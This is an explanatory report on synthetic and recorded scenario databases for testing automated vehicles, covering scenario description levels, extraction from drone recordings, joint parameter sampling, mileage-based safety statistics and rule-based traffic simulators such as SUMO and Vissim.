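# Synthetic scenarios for developing automated vehicles: what-if databases and their validity for mixed traffic

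## What a scenario database is and why synthetic cases are added to it

A scenario database is a searchable store of traffic situations that engineers use to build and test automated vehicles. Each entry, or scenario, describes a stretch of traffic over time: the road, the people and vehicles on it, what they do and where they are heading. A developer might search for every left turn across a cycle path in the rain, then run the results in a simulator with its own software driving one of the cars. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work, including roads, speeds and weather. Some entries come from recordings of real traffic, and others are synthetic, meaning a model produced them. Developers add synthetic entries because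 recordings contain few dangerous moments and almost nothing of the traffic that will exist when many cars drive themselves.

### One right turn, from a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of scenario. The most general, the functional scenario, is described in words, such as "a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the street it is entering." This lets experts from different fields discuss hazards before anyone has written code. They need an agreed vocabulary, because otherwise a safety engineer and a programmer may understand "crosses" differently.

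A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. For the right turn, illustrative ranges are a car speed of 5 to 20 km/h, a turning radius of 6 to 15 metres, a walking speed of 3 to 7 km/h, and a distance of 0 to 5 metres between the pedestrian and the kerb when the car starts to turn. Each range can have a probability distribution that shows how often each value occurs on real roads.

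A concrete scenario fixes every value. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, specifies a version of this turn in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). For a nearside turn, which is a right turn in countries that drive on the right, the protocol sets the car's speed at 10 km/h. The car's path tightens over 22.85 degrees to a radius of 8 metres, holds that radius for 44.30 degrees and straightens over another 22.85, for a total of 90 degrees. An adult dummy crosses the junction on a path that leads to a collision unless the car brakes.

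Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. One logical scenario can produce many concrete ones. For a right turn, four parameters with ten values each already give 10,000 concrete scenarios.

Menzel and colleagues allowed a logical scenario to link its parameters, for example by requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the car it overtakes. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, report that practitioners ignored this option and that OpenSCENARIO XML, the usual file format for simulators, never standardised it. Without such a link, someone who draws speed and radius independently for the right turn will sometimes get 20 km/h on a 6-metre radius. That gives a sideways acceleration about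 half that of gravity, which hardly any driver would choose.

Neurohr and colleagues also found that "concrete scenario" had acquired two senses. It can mean a complete record of where everyone was at each moment, or only a starting scene with instructions from which a simulator computes the rest. Recordings supply the first kind, but tests need the second, because the vehicle under test, whose driving system engineers are examining, must be free to brake earlier or later than the recorded driver did. Neurohr and colleagues place an abstract level between functional and logical scenarios, and at this level formal rules replace both prose and ranges. For example, "the pedestrian is on the crossing while the car is turning" becomes a constraint, and software looks for scenarios that satisfy it.

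### Six layers

The levels set how precisely a scenario is described. A separate scheme sorts the scenario's contents into six layers. This scheme grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to towns.

| Layer | What belongs there | In the right-turn case |
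|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights as objects | Shape of the junction, the crossing |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps | A hedge on the corner |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, markings under snow | Works that close the pavement |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles (parked ones too), pedestrians, animals | The car, the pedestrian, a parked van |
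| 5. Environment | Weather, light, wet or icy surface | Low sun, wet asphalt |
| 6. Digital information | Signal states, messages between vehicles | The car's green light |

Scholtes and colleagues compare the scheme to a board game. Layers 1 to 3 are the board, layer 4 holds the pieces, and layers 5 and 6 hover above and affect both. An object can be described in more than one layer or move between layers. A traffic light is in layer 1 but its current colour is in layer 6, and a tree moves from layer 2 to layer 4 while it falls and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. The PEGASUS version kept signs and markings in layer 2, where Scholtes and colleagues put roadside structures, so the same stop sign can have different layer numbers in two databases.

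Separating the layers saves work because layers 1 to 3 stay constant during a scenario. One map can serve many recordings of the same junction, and an engineer testing route planning can leave out the weather. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023) found in their survey, *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, that most ways of making new scenarios change layer 4. The layers exclude goals and intentions because nobody can observe them from outside. A recording therefore shows that the pedestrian crossed but not where they were going, so a simulation that lets the pedestrian react to a different car has to assume a destination.

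### Where the entries come from

In knowledge-based collection, experts write scenarios from a system's specification, traffic rules, guidelines and accident reports. In data-driven collection, software searches large datasets for them. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, used the data-driven method for the carmaker Opel, with drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen. In one recorded scene, similar to the example above, a car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing, then accelerates and turns right once the pedestrian has cleared its path.

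Weber and colleagues treat the data-driven and expert-based approaches as complementary. Data may cover the ordinary range of traffic better, while experts are better placed to supply cases too rare to have been recorded. They count simulated traffic as a data source, so the same search can add both synthetic and recorded scenarios to the database.

The approaches can overlap, as Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) point out in *scenario.center*, because a search of recordings may look for situations already named in a regulation. Their database, also tried on the Aachen junctions, cuts long drives into scenarios, calculates their parameters, stores both the concrete cases and the distributions, and writes files that a simulator can run. Users can ask for one type of junction, or for one event that directly follows another. Several earlier databases, including those of PEGASUS and the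 SAKURA project, covered only highways.

Searching recorded driving data cannot find events that the cameras missed. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adopt the phrase "curse of rarity" for the problem that the events that matter most for safety are the rarest in ordinary driving data.

### Why distance cannot prove safety before launch

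A developer could instead measure safety by driving cars on public roads and counting the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to do this. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Now suppose that the fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that F = 1.09 / 100,000,000. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the test must be so long that such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

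(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The calculation favors the developer because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. It also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the others, so the test miles must have the same mix of roads, weather and darkness as the miles behind the benchmark. A fleet that stays in sunny suburbs does not meet that condition. The software must stay the same throughout, because miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The benchmark must also stay constant, but the American rate was 1.73 in 1994. The rate includes motorcyclists, who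 die about twenty times as often per mile.

A successful test would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

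Distance driven becomes more useful as evidence after launch. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its crash rates beside human benchmarks for surface streets, and reports that its cars are better than human drivers at avoiding crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Deaths are too rare for the same comparison to be very informative. According to IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, Waymo drove about 39 million miles in 2024 across Phoenix (20.9 million), San Francisco (13.5 million) and Los Angeles (5.03 million). At the 2013 national rate of roughly one death per 92 million miles, average human drivers would probably have covered that distance without a death. Few other operators can be compared publicly in this way, because IIHS notes that they publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to.

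Scenario-based testing tries to reduce the amount of test driving needed by skipping the uneventful miles. Whether simulated miles can replace real ones is a harder question, and the answer depends on how good the simulation is.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A car can cause harm even when nothing is broken. For example, its camera may work as designed but misclassify a pedestrian in a dark coat as a shadow. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. A scenario's category depends on the system, since a right turn that is safe for one ADS may be unsafe for another.

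- **Known safe.** The pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car yields. Synthetic variants let engineers check that each new software version still yields, and how far they can change the speeds before it stops doing so.
- **Known unsafe.** The pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the car brakes too late. Recordings may hold a handful of such moments. A simulator can repeat them thousands of times with nobody at risk, so that engineers can correct the weakness and test the correction.
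- **Unknown unsafe.** Nobody has thought of the case and the car would fail in it. Here simulation has to discover something, and developers let simulated road users interact freely or search deliberately for failures.
- **Unknown safe.** The car would cope, but nobody has checked. A synthetic case of this kind does no more than move into the known safe group, which still helps to show how much of the operational design domain the tests have covered.

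Weber and colleagues want their toolchain to supply known unsafe scenarios for testing and to uncover unknown unsafe ones, until a developer can argue that both groups are small enough to accept. Their simulator left out the physics of sensors, which limits the second goal. Such a simulator can produce an odd sequence of manoeuvres that nobody had listed, but it can't reveal hazards that depend on sensor physics, such as a dark coat that a sensor fails to detect.

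### More cases, harder cases and future traffic

Weber and colleagues wanted to use synthetic data to make a database larger and more complex, and to add what-if cases for future mixed traffic. These three aims recur throughout the subject. Simulating a junction for far longer than anyone filmed the real one could produce more cases. They suggested making the simulated drivers more aggressive to create more complex cases, and replacing some of the human-driven cars with automated ones to represent traffic that does not yet exist. Replacing the cars creates a what-if scenario, in which the modeller changes something, such as a driver's behaviour or the share of automated cars, and simulates the result. This was still a plan in 2021, as they had not yet put an automated vehicle into their simulation.

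In this report, "mixed traffic" means automated and human-driven vehicles on the same road, whether or not pedestrians or cyclists are present. Some authors instead use the term for cars, cycles and pedestrians that share a street.

Three more terms are needed to judge synthetic cases. A scenario is realistic if it could happen. A set of scenarios is representative if it contains them in the proportions found on real roads. A thousand right turns in which the pedestrian steps out late may all be realistic and still, as a set, be very unrepresentative of right turns. Exposure is how often a situation occurs per mile or hour of real driving. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses exposure to rate hazards, together with severity and controllability.

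Exposure is how often a scenario occurs per mile driven, and developers need it to convert simulation results into collisions per mile. Suppose a pedestrian steps out late once in every 100,000 miles of city driving, and the vehicle under test hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 simulated cases. Over 100 million miles, the vehicle would have 1,000 such encounters and one collision. If the encounters were ten times as common, the same simulation results would imply ten collisions. Without exposure, a developer can show that a failure is possible but can't estimate how many collisions it would cause.

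Recordings can supply all three for ordinary right turns, because someone can film the junction and count what happens there. They provide weaker evidence for harder cases, where the comparison rests on the few dangerous moments the cameras happened to catch. There is almost nothing to film for a street where half the cars are automated, so the modeller has to assume how people will drive around those cars, and the exposure of every scenario on that street depends on that assumption.

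## Extracting scenarios from recordings and varying their parameters

A developer can add to a scenario database without simulating traffic. Software extracts scenarios from recordings and reduces each one to a set of parameters, which an engineer then varies to create cases that nobody recorded. Weber and colleagues describe the extraction step by step.

### From drone film to database entry

The recordings of the four Aachen junctions come from the inD dataset, which contains paths that software traced from drone footage. Drivers do not notice the drone, so they behave as usual. The drone also films road users whom a parked van would hide from a car's sensors. The dataset includes about 5,000 paths of pedestrians and cyclists.

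The tracing sometimes goes wrong. In recording 17, a pedestrian appears near the middle of a junction, moving at high speed, and vanishes after about two seconds, which is probably a tracking error. The first step is therefore to check each path's speed and duration against what is plausible for that kind of road user and delete the paths that fail. Weber and colleagues concede that such rules can delete a case that matters. A person who really sprinted across the road would also leave a short, fast path.

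The software then sorts the remaining paths into manoeuvres. An engineer chooses reference points for each junction by hand, and a clustering algorithm (k-means, with these points as its fixed centres) labels every path with the arms on which the road user entered and left. In one recording of the Bendplatz junction, this failed for only two of 270 paths. One was a car, labelled SS for south to south, that made an apparently illegal U-turn near the middle of the junction. Weber and colleagues doubt that such rare manoeuvres deserve their own class, since an expert often has to judge them anyway. Automatic sorting therefore works best on ordinary traffic, and a person still has to check the unusual cases that developers most want.

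Any recorded car can stand in for the vehicle under test. For each car, the software picks out the other road users who come within 15 metres and assigns each pair to a scenario type. There are ten types for two vehicles, such as a straight crossing or a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. The same ten apply to a car and a bicycle, plus one for cyclists who ride along the pavement and never cross. A car and a pedestrian are classified only by whether their paths cross.

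The circle also limits which encounters qualify. Two cars crossing at right angles at a steady 30 km/h come within 15 metres of each other only if they pass the crossing point less than about 2.5 seconds apart. Encounters with longer gaps can qualify when one road user is slow, such as a pedestrian or a car braking to give way.

### Why the filter keeps gaps of up to 6.5 seconds

The last filter uses post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Studies of human driving usually treat a PET of 1.5 seconds or less as potentially critical. Weber and colleagues kept everything with a PET of up to 6.5 seconds, a value they took from Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 work on right-angle collisions at traffic signals.

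Their reason is that a recorded PET reflects the recorded driver's caution. Suppose a driver 60 metres from a crossing point sees a cyclist, slows from 50 km/h, averages 30 km/h over the distance and arrives 4 seconds after the cyclist has gone. Under the 1.5-second rule, this would not count as a conflict. An ADS that noticed the cyclist late and held 50 km/h would cover the same 60 metres in 4.3 seconds instead of 7.2, cutting the PET to about 1.1 seconds. Nobody knows in advance how the ADS will drive, so a 1.5-second limit would remove the case before anyone could test it.

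Weber and colleagues call 6.5 seconds a compromise between the number of tests and the risk of missing a critical case. The software still discards an encounter in which a driver lets a pedestrian cross and then waits eight seconds before moving off, although an ADS that failed to yield might have hit the pedestrian.

For the pairs that remain, the software trims the recording to the relevant seconds and uses the circle again to add the other road users nearby. It writes the result as an OpenSCENARIO file, which describes the moving road users. A simulator then combines this file with a road map in a format such as OpenDRIVE. Both formats come from ASAM, a standards association for the vehicle industry.

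### New cases from a fitted distribution

At this point the database holds only what the drone filmed. As future work, Weber and colleagues proposed turning each group of similar cases into a logical scenario and sampling new concrete scenarios from it. The example below uses illustrative numbers for a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves in ahead of the vehicle under test.

1. Measure three parameters in every recorded cut-in: the gap when the lane change starts, how much slower the other car is, and how long the lane change takes.
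2. Fit a probability distribution to the measurements.
3. Draw new values, for example a gap of 22 metres, a speed difference of 3 m/s and a duration of 4.2 seconds.
4. Fix everything else and write the file. The vehicle under test drives at 30 m/s, the other car drives at 27 m/s, and the other car moves 3.5 metres sideways along a smooth curve.

If neither car brakes, the gap shrinks by 3 × 4.2 = 12.6 metres during the lane change. That leaves 9.4 metres, and the cars collide 3.1 seconds later unless the ADS slows down. The other car follows a formula, so the case needs no model of how people drive.

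Drawing each parameter independently from its own distribution causes problems here, as it does with the speed and radius of the right turn. One draw might give a gap of 9 metres, a speed difference of 6 m/s and a duration of 5 seconds. Each value is ordinary on its own, but with this combination the gap closes after 1.5 seconds, when the other car has moved only about 0.7 of its 3.5 metres sideways. The vehicle under test is already drawing alongside, so the other car can't cut in ahead of it. A simulator will run the file anyway and may report a side collision that has little to do with cut-ins.

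Requiring the gap to exceed the speed difference times the duration would remove draws in which the gap closes before the cut-in ends, but it would not correct the proportions among the rest. Suppose 10% of recorded cut-ins have a gap below 10 metres, and in 10% the other car is more than 5 m/s slower. Independent sampling would combine the two in 1% of the new cases. If real drivers avoid the combination, so that it occurs in only 0.1% of cut-ins, the synthetic set contains it ten times too often, and the estimated rate of collisions arising from it is also ten times too high. Independent sampling can also make a dangerous combination too rare, for example if drivers in a hurry tend to both leave short gaps and change lanes quickly.

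### Sampling all the parameters together

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, estimated one joint distribution for all the parameters to keep the combinations that drivers produce. Their data came from 63 hours of driving, in which 20 drivers took the same sensor-equipped car along a prescribed route, mostly motorway. The recordings contained 1,150 cases in which the car ahead slowed down and 289 cut-ins. The researchers used 80% of each group to generate new cases and kept 20% for checking.

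They began with 103 parameters for a cut-in: the other car's speed and sideways position at each of 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed of the vehicle under test and the initial distance between the two. With this much detail, they did not have to assume that the other car keeps a constant speed or follows a simple curve.

A few hundred cases are far too few to estimate a joint density over 103 numbers. Many of the numbers are nearly redundant, though, because a car's speed at one moment is close to its speed at the next. De Gelder and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the patterns that explain most of the variation. Each scenario x is then approximately an average scenario μ plus a few patterns u:

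x ≈ μ + σ₁v₁u₁ + σ₂v₂u₂ + … + σ_d v_d u_d

The σ values give the overall strength of each pattern and are the same for all scenarios. Only the d numbers v₁ to v_d differ between scenarios. Four patterns cover 90.4% of the variance in the braking cases, and three cover 84.5% in the cut-ins. Using so few patterns smooths the scenarios somewhat, so brief changes in acceleration disappear.

The next step, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve around every recorded scenario and averages the curves. To generate a new scenario, the software picks a recorded one at random, shifts its v values by a random amount drawn from the bell curve, and converts them back into 103 numbers. A short gap therefore keeps roughly the speed difference it was recorded with.

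De Gelder and colleagues also needed a score for the new set. They used the Wasserstein distance, D, which is the least average distance by which one must move the cases of one set to turn it into the other. On D alone, copying the recordings does very well, although it adds no variety. The score therefore includes a penalty for new cases that lie closer to the data behind them than to the cases held back for checking:

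M = D(check, new) + 0.25 × [D(check, new) − D(source, new)]

Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Car ahead brakes | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced parameters, joint density | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Reduced parameters, sampled independently | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Reduced parameters, joint Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Hand-picked parameters, joint density | 2.65 | 1.70 |
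| Hand-picked parameters, sampled independently | 2.31 | 1.67 |

For the braking cases, the joint method did better than copying the recordings, which scored 0.97. Most of that advantage comes from the penalty, since D was about the same for both. De Gelder and colleagues defended the weight of 0.25 with an experiment on artificial data, where they could draw 10,000 check cases and estimate the true distance well. With that weight, the score followed the true distance closely. However, they had drawn the artificial data from their own fitted model, which favours their method, and they could not explain why 0.25 works.

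The hand-picked parameters did much worse. They force the speed into a fixed shape, a sine curve for braking and a constant for cut-ins, and in this test the shape mattered more than the dependence between parameters. Sampling the parameters independently did not worsen the results for cut-ins. This is less surprising for the reduced parameters, because the decomposition removes the linear correlations between them, and the small number of cut-ins makes any remaining dependence hard to detect.

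The hand-picked result is harder to reconcile with the worked example above, but the score is an average over the whole set. A few impossible cut-ins in a thousand would barely change it, yet those few are the most likely to end in a simulated crash. The score also shows only that the new cases resemble the driving of the same 20 people on the same route.

### Where the recordings stop

Each case sampled this way is a recorded case with small changes. De Gelder and colleagues warn that if the data contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-in, the method is unlikely to produce one, even if the engineer deliberately oversamples dangerous cases. An event that happens once in 1,000 hours had about a 6% chance of appearing in their 63 hours of data.

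Kernel density estimation assigns some probability to values beyond the most extreme recording, but the amount depends on how wide the engineer makes the bell curves. Suppose the shortest gap among 231 recorded cut-ins is 8 metres, and consider only that case's contribution. With a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 metre, a new gap below 4 metres turns up about once in 7 million samples. With 2 metres, it turns up about once in 10,000. The estimate changes by a factor of about 700 with no new data. Smaller datasets also need wider curves. The best width for the cut-ins was 1.5 to 2 times that for the braking cases.

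An engineer can instead fit a formula with a long tail, such as an extreme value distribution. This produces cases beyond the data, but how common they are then depends on the chosen formula. More recordings would help, and so would accident data, which include many such cases but give little information about how often they occur in ordinary driving.

The method is also limited in how it handles people's reactions. A fixed path works for a cut-in or a braking car ahead, because de Gelder and colleagues could assume that the other driver does not react to the car behind. It fails for a pedestrian who waits to see whether the car will stop. For such cases, the researchers suggest sampling the parameters of a driver model instead of a path.

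### How working databases store and label entries

Schuldes and colleagues ran their database, scenario.center, on the same Aachen recordings. The software divided 13,499 paths into 7,538 stretches of driving, each from the viewpoint of one vehicle, and found 59,253 "base scenarios" in them. A base scenario is a relation between two road users over time, such as following or crossing. The team checked 150 of these by hand and found no errors. By the same arithmetic as for a test fleet without deaths, the error rate could still be as high as about 2%, or nearly 1,200 entries.

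To search, a user links boxes on a screen: a car, a cyclist, "following", "approaching" and "right after". The user can then download the matches as recorded, or in a version where a driver model takes over when a replay would cause a false collision. The software can also sample new cases by following the causal links between parameters, so it doesn't have to estimate every relation at once. Anyone can try a demonstration on the web.

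Labels also matter for sampling. One of the four junctions has a speed limit of 30 km/h and the others 50 km/h, and encounters with a short time to collision are rarer at the slower junction. An engineer who samples from all four together to test a car for 30 km/h streets will get too many of these encounters.

StreetWise, the database of the Dutch research organisation TNO, labels scenarios with tags arranged in trees. "Driving forward", for example, branches into decelerating, keeping speed and accelerating. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues explain that a scenario belongs to a category if it carries all of the category's tags. The database stores fitted curves and parameters, not raw sensor data, so it depends less on which sensors made the recording. It also provides the exposure of each category.

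Users reach StreetWise through a web page or a programming interface and can export OpenSCENARIO test cases. According to TNO's *StreetWise* page, TNO can process sensitive data at the client's premises. The page doesn't state the database's total size and mentions only a proof of concept with 1,000 hours of driving that ended in 2020. Access is by arrangement, and TNO (2025) offers demonstrations on request. TNO has also connected StreetWise to DeepScenario, a company that extracts road users' paths from aerial recordings.

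Safety Pool, run by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, is reportedly much larger. In an interview, *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023), Warwick's Siddartha Khastgir said it had more than 250,000 scenarios and 500 member organisations. Members start with access to a public section. They earn credits for the restricted section by contributing scenarios, which the operators score for quality and quantity, and they cannot buy access. Users can search by operational design domain, and each scenario has a version for people to read and one for simulators to run.

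The totals are not comparable because Safety Pool's entries can be logical scenarios with ranges of values, each of which could produce thousands of tests, whereas the 59,253 entries in scenario.center are overlapping pairs of road users from four junctions.

ISO 34504, a standard for sorting scenarios by tags, appeared in 2024 and should make searches across databases easier. De Gelder, who chaired the standard's development, explains in TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that it deliberately leaves some terms open. For instance, it has a tag for a vehicle that moves faster or slower but does not specify by how much, so two databases can follow the standard and return different cases for the same query. Schuldes and colleagues found that many simulation tools also support only part of the OpenSCENARIO file format and may interpret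 it differently, so one cut-in file may play out differently in two simulators. According to CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, the SYNERGIES project is linking Safety Pool, StreetWise, the French database ADScene and others so that users can search them together.

Users searching the three databases together would need to know which entries are synthetic. StreetWise separates stored scenarios from the test scenarios it samples from them, but de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues note that scenarios invented by experts can also enter a scenario database. Khastgir distinguishes entries that come from data, such as accident records and insurance claims, from those that come from analysis of how a system could fail, but he mentions no label that would let users filter by origin. Scenario.center accepts real and simulated drives in the same input format, and Schuldes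 and colleagues describe no tag to distinguish them afterwards.

Without such a tag, an engineer could fit a distribution to a mix of recorded cut-ins and cut-ins sampled from an earlier fit. The second fit would appear to rest on more data, although nobody had recorded more driving.

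## Generating traffic with rule-based simulators

A path sampled from recordings cannot react to the vehicle under test. Road users in a microscopic traffic simulator can react, because the program moves each one separately according to rules that take account of the others nearby. Traffic engineers developed these simulators to plan roads and time traffic signals, and developers of automated vehicles now use them too. Two prominent simulators in this work are SUMO, which is open source, and Vissim, a commercial product of the German company PTV.

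### One time step

A traffic simulation first needs data on which road users will arrive, when, and where they are going. Flötteröd and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO Simulation of DLR’s Research Intersection*, took this information from camera recordings of a junction in Braunschweig run by DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Between 7 and 8 am the cameras tracked 1,279 road users. Some tracks broke off halfway, and some road users classified as pedestrians were moving along the cycle crossings at cycling speed. After corrections and deletions, 1,168 road users remained. Their first and last recorded positions gave the origins and destinations.

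The researchers did not have the program that controls the junction's traffic lights, so they copied the recorded red and green phases. This is enough to replay the recorded hour, but in a what-if scenario with twice as many cars, the copied phases would not adapt as the real lights would.

The simulator then repeats a cycle, whose order and details differ between programs:

1. Vehicles and pedestrians that are due enter at the edge of the map, if there is room.
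2. The traffic lights change if their plan requires it.
3. Each driver's acceleration follows from the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it.
4. Drivers change lanes if another lane is faster, or necessary for their route, and has a large enough gap.
5. Drivers without priority go or wait.
6. Pedestrians take their next step.
7. Everyone moves to a new position, which the simulator records.

In SUMO, a simulation step lasts one second by default, and a driver's reaction time equals the step length. A car at 15 m/s therefore travels 15 metres before its driver can respond to anything new. Many users choose shorter steps, such as a tenth of a second.

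### How a simulated driver follows another car

The rule for step 3 is a car-following model. A widely used one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, designed for motorway traffic. It gives the acceleration of the following car as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s\* / s)²]

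where s\* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment:

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Three quantities describe the current situation:

- v is the car's speed.
- Δv is how much faster it is going than the car ahead.
- s is the gap between the two bumpers.

Five parameters describe the driver:

- v₀ is the desired speed on an empty road.
- s₀ is the minimum gap, which the driver keeps even in standing traffic.
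- T is the desired time gap to the car ahead.
- a is the maximum acceleration.
- b is the braking rate that the driver finds comfortable.

The exponent 4 sets how quickly acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed. Treiber and colleagues chose it as a compromise between unrealistic extremes. They also left one term out of s\* to keep the model simple.

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its desired speed is 20 m/s and its minimum gap is 2 metres. Since Δv is zero, the last term of s\* disappears. With a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds,

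s\* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 m
acceleration = a × [1 − 0.316 − (24.5 / 20)²] = −0.82a

The car brakes, because the driver would like more room. With a desired time gap of 0.8 seconds,

s\* = 2 + 15 × 0.8 = 14 m
acceleration = a × [1 − 0.316 − (14 / 20)²] = +0.19a

The car now speeds up. If the car ahead stays at 15 m/s, the cautious driver settles about 30 metres behind it and the impatient one about 17 metres.

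This is a what-if scenario in its simplest form, and the effect grows when the car ahead slows suddenly. Suppose a is 1 m/s², b is 2 m/s², and the car ahead is suddenly 5 m/s slower. The cautious driver, at a gap of 30 metres, brakes at 2.2 m/s², slightly harder than the comfortable rate. The impatient driver, at 17 metres, brakes at 5.0 m/s², two and a half times the comfortable rate.

The IDM is collision-free, as Treiber and colleagues point out, so it suits traffic research better than safety testing. A car approaching a stationary obstacle has to brake at v²/(2s) to stop in time, and the model brakes at roughly the square of that value, divided by b. At 15 m/s and 45 metres, with b set to 2 m/s², the car needs 2.5 m/s² but brakes at 3.1, and this overreaction lets it regain control. An engineer who shortens T therefore gets drivers who follow closely but always pay attention. To simulate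 a driver who looks at a phone and brakes late, the engineer has to add a delay or an error to the model.

Vissim uses the Wiedemann model, which sorts drivers into four states: driving freely, approaching, following and braking. A driver moves between states when the gap to the vehicle ahead or the difference in speed crosses a threshold. While following, the driver does not correct every small change, so the gap drifts back and forth as it does in real traffic. Ten parameters set the thresholds in the motorway version.

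Abdelhalim and Abbas (2022), in *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation*, object that drivers in this model respond only to the present instant. A real driver who sees danger coming plans a response and carries it out over several seconds. They simulated one hour at a junction in Blacksburg, Virginia, with Vissim's default model and with their own model, fitted to video from the site. Of 2,667 vehicles, 31 had a time to collision (TTC) of 1 second or less with the default model and 210 with the fitted one. Both counts come from models, so we cannot tell from this comparison which is closer to the real junction, but it does show that the choice of car-following rule can change the number of near misses almost sevenfold.

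### Changing lanes, giving way and walking

Car-following models cover a single lane, and separate rules govern lane changes and priority. The priority rules directly affect which dangerous cases a simulator can produce. Suppose a left-turning car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the rule lets it go when the next oncoming car is at least 5 seconds away. If the oncoming car keeps its speed, the turn cannot have a PET below 1 second, even if real drivers at that junction often take smaller gaps.

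Vissim offers a social-force model for pedestrians, based on an idea from Helbing and Molnár's *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. The model represents a person's motivations as forces. One force pulls the pedestrian towards the destination at a preferred walking speed. Others push the pedestrian away from people and walls, and grow quickly as the distance shrinks. Friends or shop windows may attract the pedestrian. Forces from anything outside the field of view are weaker, half as strong in Helbing and Molnár's simulations. The sum of the forces gives the change in walking speed and direction.

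In such a simulation, people walking the same way form lanes, and two crowds at a narrow door take turns to pass through, although nobody programmes in group behaviour. Real crowds do both, which shows that the model can reproduce crowd patterns. The original model contains no cars, so this agreement does not show whether it can also predict when one person will step in front of a car.

### Six recorded scenes in two simulators

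Weber and colleagues designed a toolchain that combines a model of the vehicle under test, a traffic simulation and a control program that selects the cases, synchronises the other parts and logs the results. The Aachen recordings supply scenarios directly and also provide the traffic volumes, routes and behaviour for calibrating the simulation. The simulated paths then go through the same extraction steps as the recorded ones.

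All of this depends on how well the simulator imitates real traffic. Weber and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce six recorded scenes in Vissim and SUMO. In three, a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist moved undisturbed. In the other three, a car interacted with another car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. They describe only the scene with the car and the pedestrian in detail, in which the car brakes at a crossing and then turns right. Both simulators used the Wiedemann model for the car. Vissim moved the pedestrian with social forces, while SUMO used a simpler built-in model.

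Both simulated cars matched the recording well on the approach to the crossing, where the real driver kept to the middle of the lane. The paths separated in the turn because the real driver left the middle of the lane and the simulated cars could not. Vissim's pedestrian stayed close to the recorded path, while SUMO's followed a more angular path.

Vissim could also approximate the car's braking and acceleration, partly because users can mark zones where cars slow down. SUMO had no comparable option. Its car changed acceleration in jumps and once made an emergency stop where the real driver had slowed normally. Weber and colleagues attribute the jumps to SUMO's version of the Wiedemann model, which allowed only four acceleration values, and to its cruder handling of cars and pedestrians.

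The simulated paths are too uniform because the road network fixes them in advance. Vissim lets an engineer draw smooth curves through a junction, while SUMO joined the lanes inside the junction with angular connections. In both, every car on the same route follows the same line. The real drivers at the Bendplatz junction spread out, even when they started in the same lane and took the same exit. This matters for testing because a driver who cuts the corner passes closer to a cyclist waiting at the kerb, and the simulated drivers never cut it. Neither simulator had a dedicated model for cyclists, so Weber and colleagues had to adapt a model of car drivers.

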